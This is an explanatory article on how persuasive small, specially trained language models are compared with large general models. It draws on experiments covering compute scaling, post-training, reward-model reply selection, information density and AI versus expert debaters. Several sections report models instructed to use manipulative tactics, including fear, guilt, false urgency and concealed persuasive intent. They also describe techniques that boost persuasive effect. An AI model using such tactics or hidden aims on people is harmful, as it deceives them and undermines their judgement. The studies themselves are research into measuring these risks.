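# Persuasion by narrow, targeted AI systems compared with large general-purpose models

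## What "narrow", "targeted" and "general" mean, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, hold a conversation or argue a case. In a typical experiment, a paid volunteer chats with a model for a few minutes about a political issue, and researchers check whether the volunteer's opinion has changed, which it usually has. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average shift of about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in three large British experiments.

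The best-known language models, such as GPT-4o or Claude, are general-purpose, built for tasks ranging from writing code to planning holidays. Few companies can afford to make one. A political campaign doesn't need most of those abilities, so it might take a small model that runs on a laptop and train it only to win people over to its candidate. Whether that model could persuade people as well as the best general chatbot affects who is able to do harm by persuasion. The answer depends a good deal on what "small", "general" and "persuade" mean.

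### How a language model is made

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The model predicts the next word in a passage, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly towards a better prediction, and this repeats over trillions of words. Researchers express a model's scale as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, has 8 billion parameters and took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶, about 280 times as many, but this estimate relies on hints from industry insiders.

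Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on far fewer examples to shape how it behaves. Post-training can make a model polite, good at mathematics or more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of post-training models to persuade. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 dialogues that had already changed people's minds. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how far each is likely to shift the listener. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best score. With the reward model, the small Llama was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

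Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on how the developer releases the model. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes their weights and anyone can download, run and retrain them. OpenAI keeps GPT-4.5 on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

People call a persuasive AI system "narrow" for four different reasons, and what is true of one kind of narrow system may well not apply to another.

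Single-function systems do only one thing, such as ranking posts in a social media feed or deciding which advert each user sees. Both of these influence people by selecting from material that somebody else made, without writing any text themselves. Results from conversation experiments do not automatically apply to such systems. Tadepalli (2026) excludes them from *Where is all the AI persuasion?* because he wants to know whether the experiments predict effects in public life, and the experiments are about communicating information and opinions directly.

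A specially trained model is a language model, usually a small one, that its owner has post-trained to persuade. It can still talk about any subject, if clumsily, and only the purpose of its last round of training is narrow. It can also be hard to decide what counts as part of such a system. A retrained GPT-4o served as the reward model that picked the small Llama's replies, so the system as a whole was not small.

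An instructed general model has had no special training. Someone takes a model such as GPT-4o or Claude and adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally does not see, to make it argue one case in one setting. With a different prompt, the same model could act as a tutor. Much of the experimental evidence comes from persuaders of this kind. For example, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and other frontier models, used as their developers supplied them, to get people to sign a petition.

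Sometimes "narrow" describes the audience. Targeting means using data about people to choose whom to address or which message to send them. Personalisation means writing or adapting a message to fit one person. A campaign can target without personalising, for example by posting the same pensions leaflet to everyone over 65. A chatbot that talks to anyone who uses it, but adapts its arguments to what each person has told it, is personalising without targeting. Any type of system can be used for either.

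The question about the campaign's laptop concerns special training, but people often answer it with evidence about other kinds of narrowness. For example, if GPT-4o is instructed to persuade people about rail fares and succeeds, that is a result about a large model given a narrow task.

Suppose a bank puts an assistant in its app. If the assistant runs on a general-purpose model instructed to discuss only the bank's products, it is an instructed general model, and it has all of that model's knowledge and fluency, however modest it looks. The bank could instead retrain a small open-weight model on sales conversations that ended in a loan, and customers might not notice any difference. Neither version is targeted, since customers open the chat themselves, but both can personalise heavily because the bank can see their accounts.

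A campaign's texting bot is targeted because someone chose which phone numbers it texts, whether the model behind it is large or small. Tadepalli cites one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted. A comparison of small and large bots therefore has to keep the audience and channel the same, or it will mostly measure differences between the phone lists.

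A shop's recommender is a single-function system. In the terms above, it does targeting, because it chooses which existing product to show each shopper, though shops like to call this personalisation. It gives the shopper no argument, and its effect would be measured in sales rather than opinions. Many shops could add a chat window that explains why the top item is a good fit. This would combine the recommender with a language model, and testing either part alone would not show what the two can do together.

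### Persuasion and manipulation

In everyday speech, persuasion covers both a good argument and a con. Researchers separate the two by how the influence works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), classes manipulation as a kind of persuasion rather than its opposite, though this is mostly a difference of vocabulary. The study also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options appear. A shop's recommender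 is closer to nudging than to argument or deceit.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how a model tried to influence people separately from whether it succeeded, because a change of opinion does not reveal which kind of influence produced it. Some of their 10,101 participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro under instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Others talked with the same model when it had the same sort of hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the conversations about public policy, an AI judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Explicit instructions to manipulate did increase influence on some measures in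 other tasks, strengthening more people's existing leanings in finance and reversing more people's leanings in health. Manipulation can evidently add to influence, but the amount of it in a conversation is a poor guide to how much the conversation influenced someone.

Secrecy makes many cases hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation in conversations with AI, lists as one sign a gap between the stated aim and the real one, such as an offer of help that is really an attempt to sell something more expensive. The bank's assistant shows this sign if it poses as a neutral adviser while steering customers to the most expensive loan, even if everything it says is true. A texting bot that opens by naming its candidate does not, regardless of the quality of its arguments. The petition experiments of Hackenburg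 and colleagues also show it, because their prompts told the models not to reveal their persuasive intent. Participants could check the arguments they read, but learned the persuader's purpose only afterwards. A good deal of the evidence on "persuasion" therefore includes at least one element of manipulation.

There is no agreement on whether language models have intentions, so deception is hard to define by what a model meant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this problem by calling a system deceptive whenever its output is false or leaves people with false beliefs. However, this definition counts mistakes as deception, as well as lies.

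### Measuring an effect

To see how persuasion is measured, suppose 300 people rate a plan for free buses from 0 to 100, and their average rating is 50. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of three groups. One group chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, another reads a leaflet supporting the plan, and the third chats with an AI that argues for the plan. Afterwards, everyone rates the plan again and can sign a petition.

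| Group (100 people each) | Average rating afterwards | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on an unrelated subject | 51 | 20 |
| Leaflet for free buses | 55 | 25 |
| Chat with the AI persuader | 58 | 30 |

The persuasive effect of the chat is 58 minus 51, or 7 percentage points (pp). The persuader's group rose by 8 pp, but people who had heard nothing about buses also rose by 1 pp, perhaps because being asked twice made them reconsider. We can subtract one group's result from the other's because people were assigned at random, so the groups should differ on average only in the treatment. With enough people, chance differences between the groups become small.

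Many papers instead report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If it is 25 points here, an effect of 7 points is 0.28 standard deviations. This lets readers compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point scale, but the size of the unit depends on how much people's answers vary. In a group with more similar ratings and a standard deviation of 20 points, the same effect of 7 points would be 0.35 standard deviations.

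The signatures can also mislead because the same difference can be reported in several ways. The chat produced 30 signatures and the unrelated chat 20, so the effect is 10pp. This is also a 50% increase in signatures, or an odds ratio of about 1.7, since the odds of signing were 30 to 70 in one group and 20 to 80 in the other. Similarly, when Hackenburg and colleagues report that a prompt stressing facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a basic one, they mean that it moved people 10.6 points instead of 8.3.

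The choice of control group matters even more. The persuader in the table has an effect of 7 points when compared with the unrelated chat, but only 3 when compared with the leaflet. The same thing happens with real data. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94pp more than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an advantage of 41%. These figures imply that, compared with no persuasion, the conversation moved people about 10 points and the message about 7. A reader who saw the same conversation reported as "3 points" in one article and "10 points" in another could easily conclude that the articles described very different systems.

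Other studies use even tougher comparisons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. By Tadepalli's summary, the AI moved views about 5 points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, which is more impressive than a 5-point gain over no message at all. In the Google DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. On the health task, the version of Gemini without orders to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already leaned towards, but this does not mean it weakened anyone's belief. The study's odds ratios cannot be compared directly with the percentage-point effects from the British experiments.

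The measured effect also depends on who is included in the average and when they are asked. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone but 15.2 for those who had disagreed at the start and so had more room to move. The researchers took nearly all of their measurements straight after the conversation. When they went back to people a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. That seems a fair picture of the average, though an average of 10 can also result from a few people changing their minds completely and many not changing them at all.

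### Attitudes, intentions and actions

A rating on a scale measures an attitude. A person can come to favour free buses without planning to do anything about them, or can plan to sign a petition and never sign it. Psychologists call the second case the intention–behaviour gap. Campaigns, charities and fraudsters usually care most about what people do.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people signed real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. They counted participants as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and pressed the button. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a few minutes of conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Attitudes in the second experiment rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The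 effects on signing and attitudes are in different units, so their sizes can't be usefully compared.

In these experiments, the methods that worked best on attitudes were apparently not the ones that worked best on actions. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, close to zero. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, still not distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for a strategy that had people settle when and how they would act, and 23.7 for one that let the model mix all the approaches.

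These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only eight points, and the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that any real link would be hard to see. Attitude studies still have some value. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat canvassers from a British fundraising firm both at changing attitudes and at raising donations of real money. But a ranking of systems by attitude change might not match their ranking by behaviour, and the ranking of small against large models is based mainly on attitudes.

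The gap also varies with the subject. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for both a small commitment, such as agreeing to see a financial adviser, and a larger one, such as staking part of a bonus payment. On public policy, the AI got more people than the cards did to agree to sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. In finance, it got more people to stake money. In health, it changed beliefs about food supplements but had no significant effect on either commitment. Findings about political attitudes are therefore an unreliable basis for predictions about loans or medicines.

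### The early claim that persuasion would come first

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, along with Altman's warning of "some very strange outcomes". Altman gave no argument for his prediction in the post, but others had offered some earlier.

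Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in 2020 that persuasion does not require general intelligence and that audience analysis, recommendation feeds and simple chatbots were already weak persuasion tools. He expected these tools to improve gradually rather than overwhelm everybody, but thought that even modest gains could damage a society's ability to reason about its problems. His list includes both single-function systems and language models, so his argument covers several kinds of narrowness.

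Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave a more technical reason. Running a company takes plans that unfold over months, and an AI gets little feedback while learning to do it. A persuasive conversation is over in minutes or hours, there are skilled humans to imitate, and the developer can ask people afterwards what they think. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. She also saw reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and political canvassing seemed to have small effects. Her estimates, which she called "very made-up", were a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and a 30% chance each for a companion bot and an assistant bot with strong influence over their users.

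The 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers partly support Altman's claim, at least for conversations in text. But the winners were frontier general-purpose models, which had also become much better at other things, so the results are weak evidence that persuasive skill can advance ahead of other abilities. Small models with special training are a better test of Barnes's argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, about one five-hundredth of the number in Barnes's budget. They trained it to predict changes in stated opinion. Barnes had already noted that these changes are easy to measure straight after a conversation, but that people do not always believe what they say they believe, or act on it.

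## Whether larger models persuade better

If persuasiveness rose steeply with scale, the few companies and governments that can afford the largest training runs would have the most persuasive systems. A campaign could use a small open-weight model on its own computers and lose little persuasiveness if the rise were slow. The best evidence comes from the three British experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The largest model tested took about 64,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

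Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes its parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. A developer can raise compute by adding parameters or using more text. Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters took about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion, because Meta used almost four times as many tokens.

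### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The usual figure for the sample, 76,977, includes many people more than once because they took part in more than one experiment.

Participants first passed a short writing test, answered questions about themselves and received a random political issue. They rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The study then randomly assigned which model they talked to, which of eight prompts the model had (one told it to tell stories, another to present facts), and whether it had any information about them. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns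 and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. Then they rated the statements again.

The conversations covered 707 issues. Part of the first experiment used only ten, which the researchers chose partly because public opinion on them was not lopsided. The other conversations used the remaining 697, which combined topics from opinion polls with policy proposals that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand.

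To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers compared 17 models that had no persuasion training. They post-trained ten open-weight models themselves, all on the same 100,000 ordinary chats, so that differences in post-training could not explain the results. For the other seven, they used versions that the developers had already post-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

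Prolific's users are not representative of the British population, but weighting the results by age, sex and education changed them little. A more important limitation is that the experiments measured only political opinions, so they do not test whether larger models would also be better at selling insurance.

### What ten times more compute buys

The researchers estimated each model's persuasive effect against the control group and fitted a straight line to the results, with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. Every tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance on that axis, regardless of the starting model's size.

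Across all 17 models, each step added 1.59pp to the effect, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Among the ten models with identical post-training, it added 1.83pp (1.42 to 2.25). Among the seven post-trained by their developers, it added only 0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it is hard to tell from these seven whether scale helped at all. Hackenburg and colleagues had reported the same three slopes in their preprint.

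| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Who post-trained it | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 | Researchers | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | Researchers | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | Researchers | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,296 | Alibaba | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 36,450 | Researchers | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 38,100 | OpenAI | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | about 38,100 | OpenAI | 11.8 |
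| GPT-4.5 | about 210,000 | OpenAI | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 464,000 | xAI | 9.1 |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the first experiment, and the rest come from the third. All three experiments included the August version of GPT-4o, which scored between 8.4 and 8.6 each time, so comparing results across experiments seems reasonable.

For the models with identical post-training, the line in the first experiment is

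effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations. For Llama-3.1-405B, C is 36,450 and its logarithm is 4.56, so the formula gives 8.8 points. The experiment measured 8.7. For the Llama with 8 billion parameters, C is 720, and the formula gives 5.7 points against a measured 5.2. So without any special training, the small model was about 60% as persuasive as one that took fifty times as much compute. That is a real handicap, but a campaign might well accept it in exchange for a model that nobody can switch off. Much smaller models are close to useless. The effect of Qwen1.5-0.5B was barely distinguishable from zero.

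The formula also implies diminishing returns. Each additional point takes about 3.5 times as much compute, so gaining three more points would take more than 40 times as much.

Even this may overstate the advantage of large models. Between the Qwen models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, compute rose about sixfold and the effect rose by 3.8 points. Between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, a similar increase in compute raised the effect by only about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. A curve predicted the results for these ten models slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. Compute is clearly not the only factor either. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama by about 2 points with nearly the same compute, perhaps because adding parameters helps more than training on more text.

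### Why finished models are hard to compare

The seven finished models differ in much more than scale. Each developer uses its own post-training, and outsiders know little about it. If one company trained a mid-sized model to argue well and another trained a huge model mainly to write software, the mid-sized model could easily be the better persuader. A trend line through the two would then suggest that scale does not help.

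Qwen1.5-72B moved people 6.3 points with the researchers' generic post-training and 8.7 points with Alibaba's. By the formula above, gaining those 2.4 points through scale alone would take roughly 20 times as much compute.

The finished models also cover a narrower range of compute, which makes a slope harder to detect. The largest took about 360 times as much compute as the smallest, compared with about 5,000 times among the models that the researchers post-trained. The compute figures for closed models are also outside estimates, most of them from the research organisation Epoch AI, and errors in them would distort the slope. The slope of 1.83 does not have this problem, because it is based only on open-weight models of known size. But the largest of those is no bigger than GPT-4o, so what happens above that scale is much less certain.

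### A hundred times the compute, or new post-training

The trend across all 17 models implies that a model with 100 times the compute of the frontier models of May 2025 would be 3.19 points more persuasive than those models, which moved people by about 10.6 points. OpenAI seems to have achieved a similar gain in seven months without making its model bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and as far as they know the two differ only in post-training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, emphasizes in *How do AI models persuade?* that this gap exceeded the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

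"Exceeded" is slightly too strong, because the 3.50-point figure includes conversations in which a reward model picked the replies. When both versions ran as OpenAI supplied them, the gap was 3.15 points, almost exactly the predicted gain. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.0 points, and the predicted gain from 2.1 to 4.3.

The predicted gain from 100 times the compute also depends heavily on which trend is extended. It is 0.6 points with the slope for finished models and 3.7 points with the slope for models with identical post-training. All of these figures assume that the trend continues far beyond any model in the study. Still, one company's change of post-training increased persuasion by about as much as, or more than, any of these trends predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

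This would also explain the odd order at the bottom of the table. Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, but the March version of GPT-4o beat it by 2.7 points.

### Single messages and conversations

Some of the same researchers had already tested how model size affects the persuasiveness of single written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used 24 models to write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They then randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read one of these messages, one written by a human, or nothing. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the frontier models of spring 2024.

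A message from a model of average size moved people 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points each time the number of parameters grew 2.7-fold (one unit of natural logarithm), so a tenfold increase added 2.9 points. This slope looks steeper than the one for conversations, but that one was measured against compute rather than parameters, and some of the smallest models in the 2024 study could barely do the task.

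Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message out of 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less had no persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for this score, the remaining link between size and persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already averaged 3, so they could not improve their scores, and neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The researchers concluded that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon reach a limit. They were tentative about using the scores to explain the link between size and persuasiveness, since they had not assigned size or scores at random.

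A model can answer objections and add facts in conversation, so a better model's advantage may be larger there than in a single message. In the British experiments, GPT-4o's 200-word message moved people 6.1 points and its conversations moved them 2.94 points more, an increase of 48%, not the 41% that Hackenburg and colleagues report. GPT-4.5's message moved people 6.9 points and its conversations 3.60 points more, an increase of 52%.

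Post-training may also matter more in conversation than in single messages. In a pilot for the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B was no more persuasive in single messages after Meta's own post-training than after training on 10,000 examples from a public dataset. Alibaba's post-training made a clear difference to how persuasive Qwen was in conversation. The models come from different companies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

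A month later, conversation had almost no advantage over the message. Among people who came back, the conversation with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the message. The researchers reported follow-up results only for GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether the extra effect of larger models fades as quickly.

### Newer models

All the models in the British experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including several newer ones, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about the US minimum wage and about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so the effects are not comparable with points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment,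 Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier study with an older Claude model found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in a similar setting. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

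The researchers may be right, but their experiments cannot separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, because all seven models were finished products and were not compared by compute. Prompt wording also mattered for GPT-5, which raised the share by 20.4 percentage points when the prompt simply told it to persuade and by 11.0 when the prompt stressed facts and evidence. For each of the other three models in the second experiment, results under the two prompts differed by only about 2 or 3 points.

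*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change people's minds on nine controversial topics. More capable models were more successful, and advanced reasoning models did especially well. This is some evidence that more capable models persuade better, but post-training can raise capability without increasing scale, so the result is little evidence about the effect of compute.

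Testing the effect of model size is much cheaper when another AI model replaces the human listener. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), compared Qwen models of several sizes as persuaders, with models playing sceptical characters as the listeners. Roy would have preferred human sceptics but lacked the time and resources, and reasoned that models could stand in for people because they learn from human writing. However, a model may change its answer only because post-training has made it agreeable. Until someone shows that such models change their answers in the same cases as people do, their responses are weak evidence about voters.

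## Why large general models persuade: the supply of information

General-purpose models no longer need special training to out-argue people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared six frontier models with people who argue competitively or professionally. The models were prepared only with a prompt, and they were more persuasive than every group of humans. But when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the best humans disappeared. General models may therefore persuade mainly by presenting many facts quickly. A small model with good knowledge of a single subject might be able to do the same.

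### AI against expert persuaders

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants from Prolific. The first three largely followed the design of the earlier British experiments, but participants discussed a policy with either a human or an AI, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something other than politics. All the AI persuaders had the prompt that had worked best before, which stressed facts and evidence.

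The human persuaders had considerable help. The researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific users tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the policies they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour.

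| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, about 13 or 14 points in every row. Even the most persuasive of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Among participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

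These AI figures pool Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so at least one newer model beat GPT-4o, but the ranking doesn't show by how much or whether the other newer models beat it too. There is little sign that newer models are much more persuasive. In the earlier British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, averaged over eight prompts. The pooled models, which were mostly newer and all used the best of those prompts, moved people only a point or two more. The comparison is rough because the policies differed.

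Chen and colleagues give separate figures for four models they tested in August 2025. On college tuition, the share of people taking the chatbot's side rose by between 18.8 percentage points (Grok 4) and 22.4 (Claude Sonnet 4), with GPT-4.1 at 19.0. The figures suggest that frontier models of the same period differ only modestly in persuasiveness, though the four did not include GPT-4o.

In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more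 than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper reported increases of 6.4 and 17.2 pence, a ratio of about 2.7. The canvassers presumably learned to persuade by talking rather than typing, so Claude's advantage might not hold in doorstep fundraising. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

Most of the AI's advantage over humans was short-lived. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

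Persuading more people does not necessarily require better arguments. *This House Debates AI* (2026) tested a language model in Oxford-style debates, where raters judged both sides. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. If AI's arguments are no better than an expert's, its lead in conversation probably comes from the quantity of information it supplies.

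### What happens when AI has to write like a human

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and started replying in less than a second. The second experiment therefore added a constrained AI, whose replies averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds.

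Its opponents were the 43 debaters who had come back for coaching. They had spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching raised their persuasive effect by about one point, which could be due to chance. The unconstrained AI beat them by 4.1 points. The constrained AI tied with them, and the true difference probably lies within about 1.7 points in either direction.

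The constraint cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. The constrained AI also seemed more human to them. Conversations had almost the same number of turns with and without the constraint, so the AI did not lose its lead because bored participants left early.

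Over about six and a half replies per conversation, the unconstrained AI wrote some 1,900 words and the constrained AI some 330. The constrained AI made a third as many claims in total, but about twice as many per hundred words. It still persuaded less, so the total number of claims a person reads apparently matters more than their density.

This test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. A 50-word reply has less room for information, but also less room to explain a point or answer an objection properly. Long, fast messages may also leave people little time to think of counterarguments, but the researchers point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

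The debaters' results are stronger evidence that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five even after coaching. The constrained AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was evidently more persuasive, whether because they chose it well or because they made it relevant to the listener.

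### How much each claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues had already suggested in their *Science* paper that AI is persuasive because it supplies many facts. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. GPT-4o counted 466,769 such claims in all. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Their first piece of evidence is a comparison of the eight prompts. The basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each gave it a strategy: stressing facts, drawing out the user's views before arguing, telling stories, showing that other people agree, appealing to the user's moral values, or borrowing techniques from parliamentary debates. The last prompt let the model choose freely among these strategies. The facts prompt beat the basic one by 2.29 points, and the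 next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37. Drawing out people's views first and appealing to their moral values both did worse than the basic prompt. These results are for AI, and the researchers leave open whether humans would do better with the same techniques.

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the facts prompt's advantage over the basic prompt is equivalent to seven or eight extra claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts.

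The researchers also estimated that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% across those that used models post-trained by their developers. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not why some people changed their minds and others did not. To calculate the 44%, the researchers first predicted people's final opinions from their initial ones. They then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the number of claims expected in each condition, and how much it improved when they also added a direct estimate of how persuasive each condition was. The first improvement was 44% of the second.

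The estimate of 0.30 points per claim works poorly outside the comparison it came from. It overestimates the effect of limiting the constrained AI to 12 claims instead of 37, which should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points but reduced it by 4.2. An extra claim probably adds less when someone has already read thirty. The estimate is too low for the reward model, which added 1.15 claims per conversation to the researchers' Llama models and raised their effect by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points each, the added claims account for only about 0.35 points of that gain, so the reward model must have been selecting replies largely for qualities other than the number of facts in them.

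A more basic problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the claims the models made. A prompt that asks for facts may also make a model sound more authoritative or write more, and either could account for some of the persuasive effect.

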